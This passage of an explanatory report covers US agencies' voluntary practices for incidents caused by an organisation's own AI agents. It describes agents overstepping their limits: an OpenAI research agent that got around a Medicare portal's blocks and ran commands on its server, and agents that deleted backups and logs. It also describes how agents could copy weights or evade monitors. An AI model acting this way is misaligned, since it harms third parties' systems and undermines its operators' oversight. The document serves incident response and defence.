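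CISA's capacity is limited. It lost about 1,000 people, roughly a third of its staff, in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The White House says CISA has since added more than 200 people in critical roles and expects over 400 more in the coming months. Even at full strength, CISA would have only a few thousand people, too few to monitor the networks of every small utility.

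CISA has done more about what to disconnect. In May it launched CI Fortify, which asks infrastructure operators to plan how they would cut their industrial systems off from suppliers, telecoms and office networks and keep running (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Operators first identify their most important customers and the equipment needed to serve them. A utility that has made and practised such a plan can give the person on call a short list of connections to cut.

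## Responding when an organisation's own agent causes an incident

When an organisation's own agent causes an incident, staff have to stop something they started themselves, and some of the damage may be in another organisation's network. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. An executive order directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

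### What counts as a rogue agent

US agencies use the term "SI control incident" for events that the press attributes to "rogue AI agents", as in Townsend's (2026) *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a legal summary in the National Law Review, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit, for defining the task's scope or ensuring human oversight. The operator is the organisation running the agent. An event that stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it is a "near-miss".

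An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The university agent that emptied another department's backup disk would count. The hijacked hotel agent would not, because an outsider instructed it, and the update agent that deleted firewall logs for a malicious insider presumably would not either.

Under the agencies' definition, an incident doesn't have to involve harm. NIST's *AI Incident Response Sketching Problem Space*, a set of slides from May 2026, used an earlier working definition that required an incident to have caused harm. The newer definition is more useful for learning from cases in which an agent broke the rules but happened to cause no damage.

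During an incident, it is hard to tell whether an agent was following instructions. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports this objection from an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. Investigators have an identity, its permissions and a log of actions, but usually don't know why the agent acted. The expert would therefore ask first whose credentials the agent used. That seems right for the first hour, since staff have to stop the agent and cancel its access whether or not it was following instructions.

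The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA has in mind "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Organisations that only use agents can also apply the practices. National Law Review calls the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents, but that description overlooks the joint guidance issued in May.

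### How it differs from a break-in

Suppose the university's agent emptied the wrong disk and also started a sub-agent to look for more space, scheduled a nightly clean-up, and moved some files to a partner university's server.

Staff may have no point of entry to find and close, unlike in an ordinary intrusion, because the university gave the agent its account. Disconnecting the research server would not stop the sub-agent if it runs elsewhere, and the nightly clean-up would keep deleting files after the agent had stopped. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop also said isolating one machine may not contain an agent, because it can reach many tools and connected services. They wanted containment to follow the agent's permissions instead.

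The university also can't clean up the partner's server or search its logs, and it may not be able to cancel every key the agent used. Only the service that issued a key can revoke it, at the request of the account holder, who may not know about the incident. For example, Lebanon24 reports that OpenCode, a coding service, told some users it had exposed their keys to outside AI providers. Some of those users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

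### The ten practices in order

The agencies group the practices into five stages:

1. Preparing: put technical controls in place.
2. Preparing: get staff and management ready to respond.
3. Detecting: monitor for unexpected activity.
4. Detecting: test the monitors and protect them.
5. Responding: collect, keep and analyse evidence.
6. Responding: limit the unwanted activity and shut it down.
7. Recovering: verify and strengthen containment before restarting.
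8. Reporting: coordinate with affected parties.
9. Reporting: notify government.
10. Reporting: share information with the public.

Many of the technical controls in the first practice, such as least privilege and a list of permitted network destinations, would also suit the update agent. The agencies are more pessimistic about these controls than they were in May, and expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The agencies are particularly concerned about agents that copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model where nobody monitors it. Shutting down the original agent does not stop a copy running elsewhere.

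The second practice includes drills, a severity scale, outside auditors and a channel for outsiders to report problems. Senior leaders should also accept the risk before a training run or evaluation starts. This would matter in a case like OpenAI's in June, when staff saw an alert and let the run continue, because a leader who has to accept the risk has a reason to ask beforehand what would make staff stop the run.

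For detection, the agencies want operators to define each agent's permitted actions and then monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. They suggest "canaries", tripwires that reveal when an agent has left its boundary, much like the decoys the NCSC recommends against intruders. Operators should also assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that the agencies advise using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, to check one another.

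The table applies the main response and reporting steps to the university.

| Step | What the agencies ask for | At the university |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Shut down the affected agent automatically and pause similar ones | The agent, its sub-agent and other agents with the same set-up |
| Revoke | Cancel every credential the agent accessed | Its own account and the administrator's login it found in a script |
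| Remove | Close routes by which the activity could resume | The nightly clean-up |
| Preserve | Model weights, environments, time-stamped logs, reasoning and rejected actions | The agent's context, the harness's log, the script and the state of both disks |
| Report | Tell affected parties, then government, and the public where appropriate | The other department and the partner university first |

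The evidence should include rejected actions because they show what else the agent tried. If an agent that emptied a university's disk also made 40 attempts to open the payroll system, all blocked by the harness, the problem is more serious than the disk alone would suggest. Preserving the environment matters because investigators may not be able to reproduce the incident.

If the university rents the model from a supplier, it can't preserve the weights, and the supplier may replace that version next month. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted contracts to assign such duties, including who notifies whom. National Law Review warns that keeping extensive evidence can conflict with privacy rules and retention schedules, and advises organisations to resolve any conflict before an incident.

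The agencies want people to verify the key facts, and they want models from a different family to cross-check them. The earlier outside review of the Hugging Face breach relied on one of the models under investigation.

Before restarting the agent, operators should rebuild the system from verified versions, confirm that the shutdown mechanism works, and check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. A replay tests only the route the agent took in that incident, so passing it is only a minimum requirement.

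The agencies also ask developers for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make it harder to detect. If developers simply penalise the model in training for every violation that a monitor catches, the model may learn to avoid the monitor and keep breaking the rules.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from government emails tabled in parliament.

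The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal's blocks were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them.

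Those blocks belonged to Services Australia, but the agencies' definition concerns limits that the operator sets. The case still fits the definition, because a request to research spending implicitly excludes breaking into a server. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

OpenAI told Services Australia about the access on 10 September, about 83 days after it happened. The gap is usually given as 84 days, counted from the American date of 18 June, but it was already early morning on 19 June in Australia. The portal stayed online for several more days after OpenAI reported the access.

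| Period, in Australian time | Length | What happened | Practices that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 3 and 4, monitoring |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia | 8, telling affected parties |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread | 8, if OpenAI had also telephoned |
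| 11 to 15 September | About 4 days | Services Australia checked the flaw, then took the portal offline | 8, sharing transcripts |

The first period may have been a little shorter, because OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, possibly earlier.

Better monitoring could have saved the most time. If a monitor had caught the agent on the day of the incident and OpenAI had given notice within 72 hours, Services Australia would have known by 22 June, 80 days earlier than it did. Instead, OpenAI found the case in a retrospective review it began after the Hugging Face breach. Such reviews are slow and expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data, and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents. The review was possible only because OpenAI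 had kept the records, which supports the fifth practice.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts. The eighth practice addresses this kind of delay, but the fifth could lengthen it, since a careful company can spend weeks verifying evidence before it tells anyone. An operator following both would need to send a short notice first and corrections later. OpenAI now says it will do this, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) lists immediate notification and regular updates among the company's new measures.

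The wording and destination of the notice probably mattered too. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" to an address meant for tips from the public. Its email disclosed what the model had done, but Services Australia first checked whether the flaw existed, and rated the incident low in impact. The agencies advise organisations to focus voluntary reports to the US government on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the reasons for them. With the same focus, OpenAI's email might have reached senior staff sooner.

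Other practices would have done little to reduce the delay. A list of permitted destinations might well have included the portal, which offers public statistics to researchers, although a monitored gateway could have flagged the agent's odd requests. Canaries in OpenAI's environment would not have detected a break-in elsewhere. Reports to NIST and the NSA would have reached Australia only if those agencies had passed them on.

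Better practice by operators could not have prevented the delays inside the Australian government. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The security chief at Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so secrecy was no longer needed to keep outsiders from using the flaw. The public learned of the breach only in late September.

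### Voluntary practices and uneven reporting duties

The ten practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Neither its summary nor The Vanguard USA's mentions a deadline for notifying victims, so OpenAI could perhaps have claimed to follow the eighth practice even with its 29-day wait.

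Legal reporting duties vary by country and type of organisation. In the United States, a 2022 law will require critical infrastructure organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the White House was still reviewing the implementing rule on 11 November. The final text will determine who is covered. Cleared defence contractors already have 72 hours to report, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, and The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would set the same limit for the Pentagon's big AI suppliers. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and the government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

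A 72-hour reporting rule that applied to OpenAI and covered foreign victims would have required a report by about 15 August, 26 days before the actual email. It would not have affected the first 54 days, because the 72 hours start only when someone believes there has been an incident. Such a rule might even favour operators that don't monitor their agents, so it needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

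The practices give victims little help. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves them dangerously exposed. He co-founded a security company and has a commercial interest in the argument, but the Medicare case supports it. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The agencies tell operators to notify victims and share transcripts, which helps only if the operator has noticed the incident and is willing to admit it.

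The practices also suit developers of agents better than ordinary users. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that the PocketOS agent deleted the company's backups along with its production database. Rebuilding the agent from verified versions would not have restored the customers' data. The same article cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent, so most organisations that need such advice are probably not AI developers.

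NIST plans to fill some of these gaps by updating its general guidance on incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part of the update would cover cyber security incidents involving AI systems, which would seem to include a hijacked agent. A possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.
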